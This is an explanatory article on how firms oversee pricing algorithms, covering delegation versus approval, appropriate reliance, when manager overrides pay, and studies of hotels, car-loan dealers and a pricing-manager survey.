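# Human oversight of pricing algorithms: how managers trust, check and override algorithmic prices

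## How a pricing algorithm sets a price and what oversight means

A pricing algorithm is a set of rules, usually run by software, that turns data into a price or a recommended price. Airlines and hotels have long used such rules for revenue management, which means adjusting prices to demand when seats or rooms are limited. Online retail and cheap computing spread the practice to ordinary goods. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) notes that Airbnb gave its hosts a price-setting tool in 2013, and cites a 2016 finding by Chen, Mislove and Wilson that about a third of the sellers of Amazon's best-selling products probably priced by algorithm. Many firms that use this software still have managers review the prices and change some of them. Human oversight means understanding the algorithm, monitoring it and, where needed, correcting or stopping it.

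A pricing algorithm applies rules to inputs, typically past sales, costs, stock levels, competitors' prices and the weather, to produce one price or many, varying by date, product or customer. Some rules are simple enough for a clerk to apply by hand, such as "match the cheapest rival, but never go below cost plus five per cent". Harder questions of oversight arise with systems that estimate demand from data and then search for the best price. These systems need not change prices often. PepsiCo, whose system is the main example below, usually revises its everyday prices once or twice a year.

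### One pricing cycle

The cycle starts with a demand forecast, an estimate of how many units will sell at each possible price. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (Llenas, Salazar-Treviño and colleagues, 2026) explains how PepsiCo's PricingAI system makes this forecast for the United States and Mexico. The forecast depends on each product's price elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a one per cent rise in price. With an elasticity of −2, a one per cent price rise reduces sales by about two per cent. Everyday prices rarely change, so the sales records contain few price changes to learn from. The model therefore builds each product's elasticity from components shared with other products, one each for the category, brand, pack size, flavour and retailer. Analysts then check that the results make economic sense, and expect elasticities between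 −2.5 and 0.

The system then searches for the prices that score best on an objective chosen by people, a step called optimisation. At PepsiCo, users tell the system to favour revenue, profit or a mixture of the two, and enter constraints such as a minimum margin, a minimum market share or a sensible price gap between small and large packs. When stock is limited, the calculation must also cap predicted sales at the number of units available. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) does this for sales events at the online fashion retailer Zalando.

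A guardrail is a fixed limit on prices, such as a maximum weekly change, meant mainly to contain mistakes. In a chain of gift shops that Spann and colleagues studied, managers added limits on overnight price changes, the highest and lowest prices, and the number of changes per week.

PepsiCo's optimiser uses the average estimate of each elasticity and ignores the uncertainty around it, because including that uncertainty would make the problem too slow to solve. Two proposed prices can therefore look equally reliable to anyone checking them, even when the evidence for one is much weaker.

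The proposed price then goes to a planner, who can override it by replacing it with another price. PricingAI lets planners test an override by entering a different price and seeing the predicted effect on volume, revenue and margin across the whole range, including the effect on competing products. Llenas and colleagues attribute much of the trust that planners developed in the system to this feature. However, the predicted effects of an override come from the same demand model that produced the original price, so if the model is wrong about demand, it will misjudge the override too.

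The seller then records how much customers buy at that price. PepsiCo retrains the demand model at each pricing cycle and uses the previous estimates as a starting point, which keeps the elasticities from changing sharply between cycles. Manual prices also provide data. When a manager departs from the usual price, the resulting sales show how demand responds at a price for which the model had little data.

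### Five degrees of managerial involvement

Firms differ most at the step where a person checks the price. In a questionnaire for pricing managers, Spann and colleagues offered five descriptions of how closely managers take part in setting prices. The right-hand column below lists what each one implies.

| Answer offered | What managers do | When the algorithm's price takes effect |
|---|---|---|
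| Not at all | Nothing; the algorithm sets prices automatically | At once |
| Programming only | Set the algorithm's rules | At once, within those rules |
| Partial involvement | Set the rules, then spot-check and adjust suggested prices | Probably by default, for any price that nobody checks |
| Final authority | Finalise every price after seeing a suggestion | Only when a manager decides |
| Complete control | Set prices with no algorithmic help | Never, since there is none |

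The scale from machine to human has a break between partial involvement and final authority. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the break by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the process needs the person's approval to continue, it stops, and they compare this person to a gate. If it continues without approval, the person is more like a switch, able to redirect the process but not required for it to run.

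In pricing, the gate corresponds to a recommendation, a price proposed by the algorithm that takes effect only if a person accepts it. The switch goes with delegation, where the algorithm's price takes effect without a person's approval. A firm can delegate and still allow overrides. Firms use both arrangements, according to *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* by Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025). Some hotel software only recommends room prices, while at Zalando the algorithm's price stands unless a manager overrides it, according to *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024).

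Baum and Laux deny that a gate gives more oversight than a switch. A person who must click "approve" on every decision, but does so without thinking, is a necessary part of the process and oversees nothing. Someone who watches a delegated system and steps in when it goes wrong may protect the firm far better. Even managers who only program the rules can exercise a kind of control in advance, provided they later review the resulting prices and revise the limits.

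*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as monitoring and intervening. To intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. A pricing manager who spots an absurd price but has no authority to change it lacks control, while one who has full authority but no idea where the price came from lacks understanding. The lack of understanding is easier for a firm to miss, because the position looks fine on the organisation chart. Intervention also goes beyond correcting individual prices. It includes retraining a model whose errors have grown over months, which is usually the job of someone other than the manager checking this week's prices.

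### Trust, reliance and understanding

Managers' opinions of an algorithm may not match how they use its prices. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. The paper reserves "reliance" for acting on that party's advice. A manager with four thousand prices to approve by Friday may distrust the software and still rely on it. Understanding an algorithm means knowing which data a price rests on and where the model tends to fail. Managers can trust an algorithm without understanding it, and those who come to understand it may well trust it less for some products and more for others.

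Firms can measure reliance more easily than they can observe either of the others. They usually measure adherence, the share of recommendations that managers follow. Llenas and colleagues report that in most markets the business accepted and carried out about 85 per cent of the recommendations from PromoAI, PepsiCo's companion system for planning promotions, and they call this "a meaningful signal of organizational trust". The figure shows that people use the system, but not whether planners rejected the right recommendations. Some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with the planners' judgment, since retailers must agree to each promotion and sometimes cannot carry it out.

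Suppose an algorithm recommends 100 prices, of which 90 are better than the manager's own and 10 are worse. One manager follows the 90 better recommendations and rejects the 10 worse ones. Another follows all 10 worse recommendations and 80 of the better ones, and rejects the other 10. Adherence is 90 per cent in both cases, but only the first manager shows appropriate reliance, which means following the algorithm when its price is better than one's own and departing from it when it is not.

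Managers who review an algorithm's prices can err by accepting bad ones or rejecting good ones. Over-reliance means accepting an algorithm's output without the scrutiny that would have caught an error. It can happen when a price looks about right because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes, people who agree with a conclusion may examine the reasoning less. Rejecting good prices can be a symptom of algorithm aversion, which is preferring human judgment to an algorithm that performs at least as well. In the classic form, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes, people see an algorithm make a mistake and trust it less afterwards, even though it still outperforms the human alternative. A single rejected price doesn't prove algorithm aversion, since the manager may have had a good reason to reject it that week.

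*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and explains why counting how often people agree with an algorithm doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. If a manager would have chosen the same price unaided, agreeing with the algorithm doesn't show that the manager can tell good advice from bad. Twenty of the experiments therefore recorded people's own answers before showing them the advice. Researchers could then measure how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right rejected bad advice. A firm could do the same by asking managers to write down a price before they see the algorithm's. However, nearly all the experiments tested lay people rather than professionals, and they used tasks with a known right answer. Managers have no such answer to check a price against, because a shop that charges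 30 never sees what it would have earned at 35.

### When an override pays

The main reason to let managers override an algorithm's price is that they may have private information, meaning relevant knowledge that is not in the algorithm's data. A small numerical example shows how sure of that information a manager has to be to justify an override.

A shop buys umbrellas for 10 each. From past sales, the algorithm estimates that at a price of *p* it will sell 100 − 2*p* of them a week. Weekly profit is the margin on each umbrella times the number sold, or (*p* − 10)(100 − 2*p*). When demand has the straight-line form *a* − *bp* and each unit costs *c*, the most profitable price is *a*/(2*b*) + *c*/2, a standard result that *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) uses. Here that is 25 + 5 = 30. At that price, the shop should sell 40 umbrellas a week and make a profit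 of 800.

The manager, however, has heard that the rival across the street will close for the week, and believes demand will really be 130 − 2*p*. The same formula now gives 32.5 + 5 = 37.5. Weekly profit depends on who has demand right:

| True demand | Profit at 30 | Profit at 37.5 | Effect of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − 2*p* (the algorithm's estimate) | 800 | 687.5 | −112.5 |
| 130 − 2*p* (the manager's belief) | 1,400 | 1,512.5 | +112.5 |

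If the manager is right with probability *q*, the override changes expected profit by 112.5*q* − 112.5(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is greater than one half, meaning the manager is right more often than not. One lucky override doesn't justify a habit of overriding, and neither does long experience unless it makes *q* high enough.

The threshold is exactly one half because both demand lines in the example have the same slope, so missing the best price by 7.5 costs the same whichever line is true. If the manager instead believes that customers are less sensitive to price, with demand of 90 − 1.5*p*, the manager's preferred price is 35. The override then gains 37.5 or loses 50, and it pays only if the manager is right more than 57 per cent of the time. The manager's working time also raises the threshold. In the original example, if investigating takes time worth 22.5, the threshold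 rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

The manager can also choose a price between 30 and 37.5. The halfway price, 33.75, gains about 84 if the manager is right and loses about 28 if the algorithm is right, so it beats 30 whenever *q* is above one quarter. The best price is 30 + 7.5*q*, which moves towards the manager's figure in proportion to *q*, the probability that the manager is right. This gives 36 for a confirmed closure across the street with a *q* of 0.8, and 31.5 for a vague rumour with a *q* of 0.2.

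People may find this sliding scale hard to follow. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that they tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight every time, whether or not they have information it lacks. A shop manager with that habit would raise the price too little in the week the rival is shut, and would keep adjusting it in weeks when there was no reason to.

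## Choosing how much authority managers keep

In the umbrella example, a manager was looking at the price. A firm with thousands of prices has to decide which ones a manager must look at, and which price applies when nobody does. It has four main choices: full delegation, delegation within a price band, recommendations that need approval, and manual pricing.

With full delegation, as at Zalando, prices can respond to new data within hours, and managers spend no time approving them. But unless someone overrides the algorithm, the firm doesn't use what its managers know that isn't in the data.

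A firm can use a price band to split authority between the algorithm and a manager. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, describe pricing-software companies whose algorithm changes a price directly if the new price falls inside an agreed range, and sends it to a person for approval if it falls outside. Managers can then save their attention for unusual prices, where a mistake is likely to cost most. However, a price inside the band can still be wrong. If the shop across the street closes for a week, last week's umbrella price may be too low but still fall inside the band. Some firms instead apply the band to the person, so that headquarters sets a price and a salesperson may raise or lower it within a limit.

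Requiring managers to approve each recommended price lets them use their private information every time and makes one person answerable for each price. In some settings, a human's final say also matters legally. But when the manager is busy, the old price stays in force, even if it is out of date. Manual pricing spares the firm the cost of building and maintaining a demand model, and it suits one-off deals with little past data.

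Having managers approve prices seems to give up the least, since they can accept the good prices and change the bad ones, but it only works if they have time. In the best-documented case, they mostly didn't have time.

### Nine hotels with software that could only advise

Garcia and colleagues obtained data from a European company that recommends room prices to hundreds of independent hotels. They studied nine of these hotels, eight in resorts and one in a city, for about 14 months each. The hotels have around 50 rooms and are family-run, so pricing takes a small part of the manager's week. The data contain almost six million daily observations of recommended and actual prices, and about 60,000 bookings. Each price is for one room type on one arrival date.

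A manager who logs in sees the current price beside the recommended one and can accept the recommendation with a single click. To set any other price, the manager has to open another screen and type it in.

Managers changed a given price every 35 days on average, while the recommendation changed about every seven days. To study how managers responded to new recommendations, the researchers focused on cases where the price and the recommendation had started out equal. When managers changed a price in these cases, they copied the exact recommendation 84 per cent of the time. Otherwise they entered their own price, passing on only 72 per cent of the recommended change on average, so a 10 per cent rise in the recommendation led to a price rise of about 7.2 per cent.

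The size of the recommended change mattered too. If the recommendation had not moved since the last price change, the chance that a manager would change the price on a given day was below 1 per cent. Once it had moved by more than 10 per cent, the chance was above 11 per cent, and managers who changed the price copied the recommendation 95 per cent of the time. Standard theories predict instead that advice loses influence as it becomes more extreme. The finding also raises a problem for price bands, which send the most unusual prices to a person for checking, because the hotel managers were least likely to substitute their own judgment when the recommended change was large.

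### Why the advice overshoots

Garcia and colleagues explain these habits with a model in which the hotel and the software company both want higher profits for the hotel, but only the manager has to make an effort to change a price. The best price change is *x* + *y* + *z*. The software's data reveal *x*, and the manager can find out *y* and *z* with effort. Profit falls with the square of the gap between the actual and best prices, so a price 10 per cent away from the best one loses four times as much profit as a price 5 per cent away.

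The manager's decision has four steps:

1. The manager sees the current price and the recommendation, and knows how much of a nuisance it would be to deal with pricing that day.
2. The manager either leaves the price alone, at no cost, or pays attention to it. Attention brings *y* to mind, which is something the manager more or less knows already, such as the hotel's chef being on leave.
3. The manager then either copies the recommendation or makes the further effort of thinking the price through, which reveals *z*.
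4. Only after that further effort can the manager set whatever price seems best.

The software company bears none of this effort, so it would like managers to change prices more often than they choose to. It can prod them by exaggerating the recommended changes. Suppose the data support a price rise of 10 per cent, but the software recommends 12. The loss from doing nothing grows with the square of the price change needed, so a manager who believed the recommendation would overestimate that loss by 44 per cent (12² is 144, against 100 for 10²) and be more likely to act.

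Managers come to expect exaggeration and discount the advice. The company can't then just stop exaggerating, because managers used to inflated figures would read an accurate 10 per cent as a little over 8 and act less often. Copying limits the exaggeration, because each time a manager clicks "accept" on 12 per cent, the hotel's price ends up two points too high. The manager may well suspect this and click anyway, since working out the right figure takes more effort. For the nine hotels together, the researchers estimate that these pressures balance at an exaggeration factor of 1.2. Their estimates for single hotels range from barely above 1 to 1.5 or more.

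The factor is smaller than the 1.39 obtained by dividing 1 by 0.72, because part of the gap reflects real disagreement about the right price. Typing in a price takes effort, so managers do it mostly when their own information contradicts the recommendation. The model also explains why managers copy large changes. Small changes get attention only from managers with time to spare, who may work out their own price, while large changes also get attention from busy managers, who tend to click "accept".

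### What delegation might be worth to the hotels

The researchers then used the estimated model to calculate each hotel's loss from mispricing under different arrangements, and compared it with the loss if the hotel never changed its prices. With managers in charge, the loss was only 1 to 2 per cent smaller, counting the managers' effort as part of the loss. With full delegation, which also removes the reason to exaggerate, it was 4 to 36 per cent smaller, depending on the hotel. About 80 per cent of the gain from delegation came from changing prices more often, 10 per cent from ending the exaggeration, and 10 per cent from sparing managers the effort of processing information.

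Delegation would cut the loss by 4 to 36 per cent, depending on the hotel. A delegated price reflects only *x*, so the cut equals the share of the variation in best prices that the software's data can explain. Managers could have discovered the other 64 to 96 per cent. They had access to the better information in all nine hotels, but they used it so rarely that delegation would still do better. In three of the hotels, it would cut the loss by less than 10 per cent.

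These results are counterfactual estimates from a model, and the researchers did not observe any of these hotels handing its pricing over to the software. The percentages refer to losses from mispricing, so a 36 per cent reduction does not mean 36 per cent more profit.

The calculation assumes that managers left prices alone because changing them takes effort. Some may instead have thought the price was right or expected guests to resent frequent changes, in which case delegation would gain less. Garcia and colleagues argue against the explanation about guests because the estimated cost of setting a price by hand is far higher than that of copying one, even though guests cannot tell the difference. The timing of the changes also suggests that managers were busy, since one hotel made 47 per cent of its price changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays.

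The researchers also had to infer the exaggeration, because they had no access to the algorithm. Software that passed on noisy estimates without toning them down would overshoot similarly, though delegation would still look attractive. The result depends more on how busy managers are. When the researchers changed the model so that managers more often had time to spare, keeping them in charge could beat delegation if they also held enough of the information.

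Garcia and colleagues leave open why the hotels don't choose delegation if it would help both sides, but suggest algorithm aversion as one reason. They also point out that a company giving only advice largely escapes liability when the advice is poor.

### Whether a right to override makes people accept the algorithm

If people avoid software because they distrust its imperfect output, letting them change that output might help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested this in three experiments. Participants used nine facts about each high-school student to forecast how the student had ranked on a maths test, and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could rely on a statistical model, but the experimenters told them that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

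In the first experiment, with 288 participants, 32 per cent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. In the second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, 47 per cent chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts, compared with 71, 71 and 68 per cent when they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles respectively. People wanted some control but seemed to care little about how much. Those offered an adjustable model also forecast more accurately, because more of them used it.

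The third experiment looked at what happens after people have used a method and seen its errors. Participants who could make only limited adjustments were about as satisfied as those who could adjust freely, and their later forecasts were better. This supports letting managers change the algorithm's prices only within a narrow band. A few per cent of freedom may be enough for managers to accept the algorithm, while most prices stay close to those it sets. However, the participants had the same nine facts as the model and no private information to add. A shop manager who knows that the rival has closed may need to move a price by 25 per cent, which a narrow band would prevent.

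Normann and colleagues later tested the same idea in a pricing game with 300 participants. Two sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper one, paying at most 4. A third of the participants set every price themselves. Another third could let software set their prices at the start of each of five games, but then had to keep its prices until the game ended. The rest could adopt the same software but override any price it recommended.

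The right to override again raised adoption, from 53 to 82 per cent on average. This 29-percentage-point gap is within the range Dietvorst and colleagues had found. Adoption fell under both arrangements as participants gained experience, and ranged from 45 to 86 per cent across the games.

But the benefit to performance did not carry over. The software had learned, by playing against other algorithms, to charge 4 as long as its rival did. If the rival undercut it, the software dropped to 1 and returned to 4 only after both sellers had charged 1 in the same round. When both sellers committed to the software, each earned 120 per round, but when both adopted it with the right to override, each earned only about 69. When the software recommended 1, participants charged more in 32 to 43 per cent of cases, which delayed the return to 4. They may have seen the low price as a needless sacrifice.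 By the last game, the market price averaged about 2.2 in the group that could override and 3.1 in the group without software.

Those low prices benefited customers, but the experiment also shows a risk of overriding one price at a time. A price of 1 made sense for the seller only as a step in a longer plan. A retailer whose algorithm plans a season of markdowns could have the same problem if managers blocked the early ones. The experiment is less informative about overrides based on new information, since every participant already knew exactly how customers would behave. It also did not limit the size of overrides, so it cannot show whether allowing only small changes would have kept more of the gain.

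Full commitment also had a drawback. A seller who delegated while the rival priced by hand earned about 57 per round, against the rival's 95. In about a third of these mixed markets, the rival repeatedly undercut the software and waited out its response. Both sellers earned less than they would have at steady high prices, but the delegating seller lost more, and the undercutting discouraged people from delegating again. A manager watching the software would have good reason to step in at that point, but participants who had committed to it could not.

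### Local knowledge against central prices

Neither set of experiments gave people useful knowledge about customers that the software lacked, but car dealers often have such knowledge. Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, studied more than two million loan applications approved by an American lender that worked only through dealerships. The lender quoted an interest rate for each loan, and a finance manager at the dealership then negotiated the final rate with the customer, up to two percentage points above the quote. The final rate differed from the quote on about 60 per cent of loans, excluding those with promotional rates, which dealers could hardly alter.

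To judge whether these changes helped, the researchers estimated how likely each customer was to take the loan at different rates. Simply comparing rates and acceptances would understate customers' sensitivity to price, because dealers charged more to the customers they judged willing to pay. Correcting for this changed the estimated elasticity for the safest borrowers from −0.38 to −1.10. The same correction made no significant difference at an online lender whose staff could not negotiate, which fits the idea that the dealers' knowledge had caused the distortion.

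On the corrected estimates, local discretion raised profit by about 11 per cent. The researchers then used data from the whole country to calculate the rate that would maximise expected profit on each loan, and applied these rates to the last 12 months of applications. Average profit would have been an estimated $3,150, 20 per cent more than the $2,626 the lender earned with dealers negotiating. Adding the dealers' adjustments to the optimised rates increased the gain by only another 0.65 percentage points.

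INFORMS, the professional society that published the study, promoted combining central optimisation with limited local discretion as the best of both worlds in its press release, *Setting prices centrally with optimization yields higher profits than local pricing*. In the study's results, however, nearly all of the benefit came from the central prices. Phillips concluded more narrowly in Columbia Business School's *Dealing in Data* (2014) that negotiation can add a lot of value when a firm's initial prices are crude, but much less when the firm has used its data well.

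The 20 per cent figure is also a counterfactual. The researchers used the same kind of demand model to choose the new rates and to predict how customers would respond to them, so errors in the model could make the new rates look better than they were. The estimate of 0.65 points is weaker still, because the researchers took the adjustments that dealers had made to the old rates and added them to the new ones. Dealers who saw the new rates might have changed fewer of them, or changed them for better reasons.

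Discretion also worked badly where the dealers' interests differed from the lender's. The lender would have earned about 14 per cent less from its own quotes than from the negotiated rates on loans to the safest borrowers, but about 2 per cent more on loans to the riskiest. Dealers tended to cut risky borrowers' rates, perhaps because they did not bear the cost of default directly.

Phillips and colleagues report that earlier surveys of firms produced conflicting results on whether local price authority helps. Among 108 American medical-equipment suppliers, those that gave salespeople the most freedom had the lowest sales and profits. A survey of 181 German engineering firms found a positive effect, which was stronger in uncertain markets. Another survey, of 124 German firms, found that profits were highest when firms delegated a moderate amount of authority. Cause and effect are hard to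 separate in such surveys, since a firm in difficulty may loosen control over its prices to win orders.

Gangadhar's dissertation at the Indian School of Business, *Effectiveness of Price Delegation*, tests this more directly by comparing two vehicle dealerships over five years. One kept central pricing. From the third year, the other let salespeople grant discounts without a manager's approval, up to the amount of commission they had earned that month on extras such as insurance and accessories. It then sold about 36 more vehicles a month than the comparison would predict, and its gross profit also rose. But the commission on extras was also new, and discounts were deducted from it, so salespeople had a new incentive to sell as well as a reason to limit discounts. With only two dealerships and no pricing algorithm, the study is weak evidence on how local authority compares with optimised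 central prices. It does suggest that a band works better when the people using it lose their own money by misusing it.

### Conditions that favour each choice

The right arrangement depends on how much a single bad price can cost, how many prices there are, how quickly they need to change, and how much managers know that is not in the data. The table shows when each arrangement makes the most sense.

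| Arrangement | Stakes of a single price | Number of prices | Speed needed | Managers' private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | Low, with mistakes easy to reverse | Very many | Hours or days | Little, or too costly to use |
| Delegation within a price band | Low inside the band, high outside it | Many, with few unusual ones | Fast for routine changes | Matters mainly for unusual prices |
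| Recommendation that needs approval | High | Few enough to examine each one | Weeks or months | Substantial, and different from price to price |
| Manual pricing | High, often in one-off deals | Few | Slow enough to work out each price | Most of what matters |

A business can have too many prices for managers to approve every change. A hotel that sells five types of room up to a year ahead has 1,825 prices at any time. If each recommendation changes once a week, about 260 new ones arrive every day, and checking them at one minute each would take more than four hours. A family hotel won't do that, so in practice it must either delegate or leave most prices out of date. PepsiCo's everyday prices rarely change, so a mistake can last for months, but planners have time to look for it.

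Most of the estimated gain in the hotels came from frequent price changes. Where the best price hardly moves from month to month, delegation therefore loses its main advantage, and a manager's slower decision does little harm.

Managers' private information is a reason to give them authority only if they use it. A firm can estimate whether they do by checking its records for how often managers set their own prices and how often they merely accept or ignore the recommendation. The firm may also be able to put some of what managers know into the algorithm. If a manager can enter the rival's closure as an input, the software can account for it in the price of every umbrella, raincoat and pair of boots, and the manager doesn't need to override each one. Knowledge about a single customer, as in the car loans, is harder to enter in advance, so a firm may do better to send some quotes to a salesperson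 and leave the rest to the model.

These conditions can also conflict. Prices may have to change within hours even though one mistake would be very expensive, for example when an airline sells the last seats before a holiday. Approving each price would be too slow, and letting the algorithm set any price would be too risky. A band with firm outer limits fits better, provided a manager can suspend the algorithm. The firm must also decide what to charge while a price outside the band waits for approval. It can keep the old price by default, but if demand has jumped, the seats may sell out at that price before a manager reviews the new one.

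## Finding out what managers believe about the algorithm

When managers can approve, change or suspend an algorithm's prices, what they do depends partly on what they believe about the algorithm. A hotel manager who thinks the software hasn't accounted for next month's trade fair will raise the room price, and will set it too high if the software already had. A survey by Spann and colleagues, the source of the five degrees of involvement, is the most direct attempt to ask pricing managers about their beliefs.

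### A survey of pricing managers

The researchers recruited respondents through the European Pricing Platform, a non-profit network with more than 25,000 registered pricing professionals, and through their own LinkedIn accounts. Of the 83 managers who took part, ten left the questionnaire incomplete and two contradicted themselves about whether their firm used algorithms, which left 71 usable answers. According to the January 2025 revision of the working paper, 87.3 per cent knew their company's pricing strategies very or extremely well, and 79.6 per cent were in charge of pricing decisions. Of the companies, 68.5 per cent had more than 1,000 employees, 79.6 per cent were over 20 years old, and 81.5 per cent made less than a quarter of their sales online.

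Of the respondents, 67.6 per cent worked at companies that used algorithms to price at least some products. The questionnaire's definition of an algorithm was broad and included detailed rules applied without software. Many of the algorithms seem to have been simple. The most common method, at 29.7 per cent, was a rule that keeps moving a price in one direction while results improve and reverses when they get worse. Adaptive machine learning came next, at 27 per cent.

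The managers also rated their agreement with 13 statements about pricing algorithms on a five-point scale. Spann and colleagues put 12 of these statements through a factor analysis, a method that groups statements whose answers tend to rise and fall together. The analysis produced three groups, covering drawbacks, benefits and customers' views, and each manager received a score for each group.

The researchers then used an ordinal regression, a method for outcomes in ranked categories, to relate managers' scores to their companies' use of algorithms. The categories, in order, were software developed in-house, software from an outside supplier, rules applied by hand, and no algorithm. A positive coefficient means that managers with higher scores tended to work at companies nearer the "no algorithm" end.

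| Score | Statements that count most | Coefficient | Predicted chance of no algorithm if the score is one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawbacks | Algorithms cannot be trusted, are a black box, give less control | 0.795 | 53% |
| Benefits | Algorithms make pricing more efficient and easier, and increase profit | 0.548 | 47% |
| Customers' views | Customers like algorithms and find them fair | −0.552 | 23% |

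For a manager with average views on all three, the coefficients imply a 34 per cent chance of working at a firm with no algorithm, close to the 32.4 per cent found in the sample. A manager one standard deviation above average on drawbacks is more worried than roughly five in six colleagues. That extra worry multiplies the odds of working at a firm with no algorithm by e^0.795, or 2.2, from about 0.51 to 1.12, which is a chance of 53 per cent.

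The coefficient for benefits shows that, contrary to what one might expect, managers at firms without algorithms rated the benefits higher than those at firms with them. Spann and colleagues say that the non-users overestimate the advantages. They conclude that managers see the benefits but hold back because they fear losing control, find algorithms opaque and expect customers to dislike them.

The survey didn't measure how much any firm had gained from its algorithm, so the non-users may have been too optimistic or the users too pessimistic. Experience could explain the gap in either case, because managers who have used a system for a few years have seen it make mistakes and have spent time cleaning its data, while those without one may know it mainly from conference talks and sales brochures.

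### How far the survey supports its conclusion

Seventy-one answers is a small sample for a regression of this kind. Given the published standard error, the coefficient for drawbacks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 1.29, so the 53 per cent in the table could be anywhere from about 41 to 65 per cent. The respondents also chose whether to take part, and people with strong views about algorithms were probably more likely to answer. Even if all the respondents had come through the pricing platform, they would make up at most about one in 300 of its members.

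The researchers surveyed each respondent only once, so they can't tell whether the worry or the absence of an algorithm came first. Worried managers may have kept algorithms out, or managers who use one every day may have stopped thinking of it as a black box and become less worried. The outcome is whether the company uses an algorithm, but the scores come from one person there, who may have had no say in the decision.

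Another problem with the outcome is that its scale ranks firms by where their algorithm comes from rather than how much they use it. A retailer that lets a supplier's software price its whole range ranks below one that prices three products with a tool it built itself. The questionnaire also asked whether algorithms priced none, some, most or all of a company's products. That would have been a better measure, but the regression didn't use it.

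The kind of business may also matter. Most of the companies without algorithms sold to other businesses, where salespeople often negotiate prices customer by customer. Managers in such firms may have less use for an algorithm and more reason to keep control of prices, even if neither causes the other. The regression includes only the three scores and does not adjust for industry or company size.

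Finally, the survey can't separate the effect of lost control from that of opacity. Distrust, the black-box complaint and loss of control contribute almost equally to the drawbacks score, so the regression shows only that the combined score matters. The distinction is important to firms because explaining the algorithm may help with opacity but doesn't give managers more control. Texas McCombs' *Dynamic Pricing Can Optimize Profits but Alienate Customers*, a university summary of the research, advises companies to open the black box so that managers can adopt and oversee algorithms effectively. That may well be good advice, but the survey compared managers at firms with and without algorithms and didn't test whether explanations change managers' views.

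Among these managers, those who worried more about algorithms tended to work at firms without them, but those who rated the benefits highly were no more likely to work at firms that used one. Another presentation about profits may therefore not win over managers who resist an algorithm.

### What managers say in interviews

Spann and colleagues also interviewed five senior figures from consultancies and pricing associations for about half an hour each. Kevin Bright, formerly head of European pricing at the consultancy McKinsey, said most models he had come across were simpler than they could have been, because decision makers wanted to see the variables they would have used themselves. If Bright is right, firms already give up some predictive power for a system managers will accept. Jean-Manuel Izaret of the consultancy BCG gave another reason for keeping prices easy to explain, which is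 that salespeople have to justify them to customers.

Kevin Mitchell, president of the Professional Pricing Society, said managers can feel that they are "losing a little bit of control over their product", which they may have built their careers around. This fear has little to do with how good the algorithm's prices are, so better forecasts won't remove it.

The interviews are consistent with the survey's results but do not independently confirm them. The five interviewees described managers they had met as advisers or through their associations, and one interviewee founded the platform that distributed the questionnaire. Consultants who help firms introduce pricing systems may also hear more about systems that people resist than about those they use without complaint.

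Managers can also be cautious without distrusting the software. In the chain of gift shops that Spann and colleagues studied, 88 of 225 stores have adopted electronic shelf labels since 2015, which let a shop change its prices without printing new tags. On average, a store began with labels in about 20 per cent of its product categories, reached 40 per cent by the second year and only 60 per cent by the seventh. Managers told the researchers that stores ran small experiments to check that the labels worked and made more money before extending them. This pace would look like reluctance in the company's records, but it may have been sensible.

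Hotel managers have more specific doubts. Egan and Haynes (2019), in *Manager perceptions of big data reliability in revenue management*, used an online questionnaire, then questioned managers at two hotels every week for at least five weeks. Although the software could set prices without them, managers took part in every stage, from collecting data to changing the price. They considered their own insights as valid as the system's data, mainly because they doubted it could interpret the local market and its customers. The less they believed in the system, the more they relied on gut instinct and the less they analysed its statistics.

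That last habit could keep distrust going, because a manager who stops looking at the system's figures has little chance of finding out where they are reliable. The study is too small to show how common this is, but Egan and Haynes also cite the Carlson Rezidor hotel group, which credited its pricing system with four million dollars of extra revenue in the first two years. Some of its managers still insisted on checking room rates before the system sent them to the reservations desk.

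Mohammed and Denizci Guillet (2025), in *Application of Heuristics to Revenue Management Systems Override Decision-Making*, interviewed 20 hotel revenue specialists with an average of almost 14 years' experience. All of them overrode their systems. One said that a "black-box feeling" reduced trust and led to more confident overrides. Another said the human brain could react to new information more quickly than a computer. A third cited past occasions when they had been right and the system had failed, though people tend to remember these better than the times when the system was right.

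Others trusted the software more and expected it to learn from them. They preferred to change its inputs, such as data or restrictions, because they thought it would then adjust its later prices. One complained that changing the final price just puts the system "on hold" and teaches it nothing. A firm can check this belief, unlike a general feeling of trust, because what the system learns from depends on how the supplier built it. A manager who wrongly thinks the system is learning may keep making the same correction for years.

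### Algorithm aversion since 2015

Discussions of managers' distrust of algorithms often go back to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which named the phenomenon. In five experiments, nearly 2,400 participants forecast either how well business students had done or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, which in most of the experiments were their own. Before choosing, each participant had seen how accurate the model was, how accurate the person was, both or neither.

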